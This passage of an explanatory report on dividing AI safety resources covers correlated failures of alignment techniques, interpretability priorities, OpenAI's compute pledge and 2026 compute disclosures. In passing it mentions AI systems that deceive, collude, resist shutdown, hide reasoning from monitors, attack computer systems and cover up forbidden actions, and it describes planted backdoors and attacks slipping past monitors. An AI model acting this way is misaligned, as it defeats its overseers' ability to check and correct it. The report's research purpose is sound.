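| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | All except cost (capability and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result | All except cost and generalisation |

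The three feedback-based techniques that clearly require few extra resources to add to today's training methods share five weaknesses: capability, deception, spreading misbehaviour, difficulty of checking and generalisation. Dung and Mai explain that all three depend on the same training process. A company that chooses safeguards mainly by how little they require may therefore end up with several that fail together.

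Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Each condition in the table threatens at most one of them, except generalisation, which threatens every technique but Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, though nobody had yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument and from earlier research, without running experiments, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory". They reason, for example, that human feedback fails with a very capable model because people can't rate answers they can't assess, and that collusion doesn't threaten this technique because no second AI is involved. Both arguments are plausible, but other verdicts are less secure. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text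 that the AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. In the discussion they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception, while the table also lists generalisation.

Even a correct table would not be enough to calculate how correlated two techniques' failures are, because that also depends on how likely each condition is and how often it defeats each technique. For example, two techniques that share one very likely weakness may fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. The table is more useful for finding possible shared causes of failure than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

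Experiments can measure some of these correlations. Dung and Mai cite one by Hubinger and colleagues, in which three standard techniques together failed to remove a planted "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Researchers could also plant 1,000 attacks and count how many get past each of two monitors and how many get past both. When each monitor misses 100, about ten attacks should get past both if the monitors' failures are independent, and up to 100 if they are not. Such tests cover only the kinds of attack that researchers think of, so they may underestimate shared failures.

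### The case for a portfolio

According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse. This shows that both companies accept the argument for using several safeguards, but not how much either spends on each safeguard.

Dung and Mai add that keeping some techniques in reserve is useful. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from already having a training method that makes resistance less likely. The Manhattan Project's small implosion group was valuable for the same reason when the plutonium gun failed.

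A portfolio can also include different kinds of protection. Most of the seven techniques are meant to make the model behave well, and a terrorist with a stolen model may get around all of them. Detecting disease outbreaks faster would still help, whether the outbreak was caused by the terrorist, a misaligned model or nature. Resilience measures like this are therefore less likely than another training technique to fail when the existing safeguards do.

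In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the US government adopt a portfolio of measures in seven areas, including transparency, resilience and diplomacy. They are unsure whether AI systems that automate AI research will cause severe harm, and whether slowing that research would do more good than harm. They therefore require each measure to be cheap, or to have clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. Like Manski's minimax regret, this requirement limits how much the government can regret if it is wrong. But it may exclude an expensive measure that would be the only effective one in the worst case.

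### The case for concentration

Some research achieves little below a minimum scale. Scientist AI, for example, would eventually require training a new kind of system from scratch, and a tenth of the necessary compute might produce less than a tenth of the benefit. A funder who gives a little to each of the seven techniques may adequately fund only the cheap ones, which share the most weaknesses.

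Experts are also scarce, and each has particular skills, so a person or team has a reason to specialise. The field can still spread its effort if different teams specialise in different problems.

Short deadlines favour work that produces results soon. Suppose an AI system dangerous enough to need better safeguards has a 20% chance of arriving each year. An 18-month project has a 72% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has a 33% chance. The longer project would need to be about 2.2 times as valuable to justify the same funding. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would need to be only about 1.2 times as valuable.

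Under the marginal rule, a funder who thinks one risk is much larger than the others should still spend the next dollar on a smaller risk if it would remove more danger there.

### Interpretability research turns to nearer problems

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly sought a complete account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December 2026, describes how the team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team still does some basic science.

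One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could investigate why. Another is that newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that read only their words less reliable. The team therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

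Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and were choosing problems that suited their particular skills. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that his view of the field had changed from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

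The better choice depends on how likely the ambitious programme is to succeed. If it has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and the modest programme has a 60% chance of producing 10, the modest programme is slightly better on average, with 6 units against 5. If the ambitious programme's chance were 10%, it would be clearly better. Nobody can estimate such a small probability precisely, and new results may change the estimate.

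One such result came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He concluded that the outlook for understanding how models work may be far better than he had feared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), judged this an important advance but did not think it meant that interpretability would soon be solved. Cammarata's result is a reason to keep some teams working on full understanding, though not necessarily to reverse Anthropic's decision.

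A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more broadly that many safety researchers had acquired a "marginalist mindset" and that much of the field was no longer even trying to solve misalignment. The commenter added that this criticism was not mainly about pragmatic interpretability. If every team chooses the project with the best chance of a modest result, nobody may attempt the one that would solve the whole problem. Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing firms choose projects that are too similar partly supports this worry. When one team concentrates its resources, it does less harm if others, such as Goodfire, pursue the approach it has given up.

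### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, after both leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to that amount and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

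Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, which suggests that some of its research needed a minimum amount of compute. In 2026, Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

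The pledge was also vague. According to Kahn, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for the first three years and most of the total in the last. The amount the team reportedly received would have been consistent with the last schedule if the team had existed long enough to receive the rest.

Even under a generous reading, the promised share could have shrunk quickly, because OpenAI calculated it from the compute it had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026.

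### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and that AI-led research used about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026) reported that Anthropic devoted between 6% and 12% of its compute to safety monitoring. EconoTimes' account is more likely to be right, because Anthropic reported the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements.

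OpenAI announced in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work would add about 20% to the compute that work uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The percentage is the same as in the 2023 pledge, but the two figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20%, OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | Share of the compute secured by July 2023, for safety research over four years |
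| 1–2%, reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team | Share of compute the team received |
| About 6%, Anthropic in July 2026 | Safety work's share of research and development compute in one week |
| About 20%, OpenAI in August 2026 | Extra compute needed to monitor the work that the new system covers |

If OpenAI's system covered half of the company's compute, for example, it would add 10% to the total. Anthropic's figure excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute could be well below 6%. A single week may also be unusual.

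Companies also have to decide what counts as safety work. Training on human feedback can make a model both safer and more useful, so a company could report devoting a larger share of its resources to safety by counting more of that training. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them easier to trust and compare.

None of these totals shows how much went to each risk. Adding grants would not solve this, because funders award them in dollars and one interpretability grant may help against both misuse and misaligned behaviour. Without a standard way to combine compute, salaries and grants, estimates of each risk's share of spending are mostly guesswork.

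### Spending now or keeping a reserve

A funder also has to divide money between this year and later ones. Money held in reserve, like the German tanks held back in 1944, is useful only if it arrives in time.

Suppose again that the dangerous system has a 20% chance of arriving each year and that grants help only if made before it arrives. If every doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, the best policy is to spend 20% of the remaining money each year. If the yearly chance is 5%, the best policy is to spend 5%. Interest on the reserve doesn't change these shares in this example, because it makes later budgets larger, but each dollar in a larger budget does proportionally less good.

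A funder might keep more in reserve if today's research will soon be out of date, or if there will be a clear warning before the danger arrives. A reserve is better suited to paying for compute than to building a field of experts, because a company may be able to rent more chips within weeks of a warning, while training new researchers takes years. Funders who control only part of the money also have to guess when the others will spend theirs.

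Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the same question for an AI company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and *capability research*, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger, so in Gan's main scenario, the company should move more compute from customers to safety research early on than later.

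In the model, this policy cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. In both cases, it removes about half of the cumulative hazard H, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. The benefit would be smaller if safety research worked less well than Gan assumes.

A company can also take compute from capability research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But the company then spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models. If finishing the most dangerous period of development would bring customers large benefits, Gan finds that the company loses less by taking the compute from customers. If those benefits are smaller, the company should take some from capability research as well.

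Some AI companies have recently delayed training to make time for safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened and tested the security of its research systems. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

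Some proposals would move resources only when AI reaches a set level. Fist and colleagues suggest that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments should give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence of how much good the same share would do in AI.

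Such a plan commits few resources before they are needed, but it requires a reliable measure of capability and enough time to act after the threshold is crossed. It also has to specify who can move the compute and, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, how to calculate the share.
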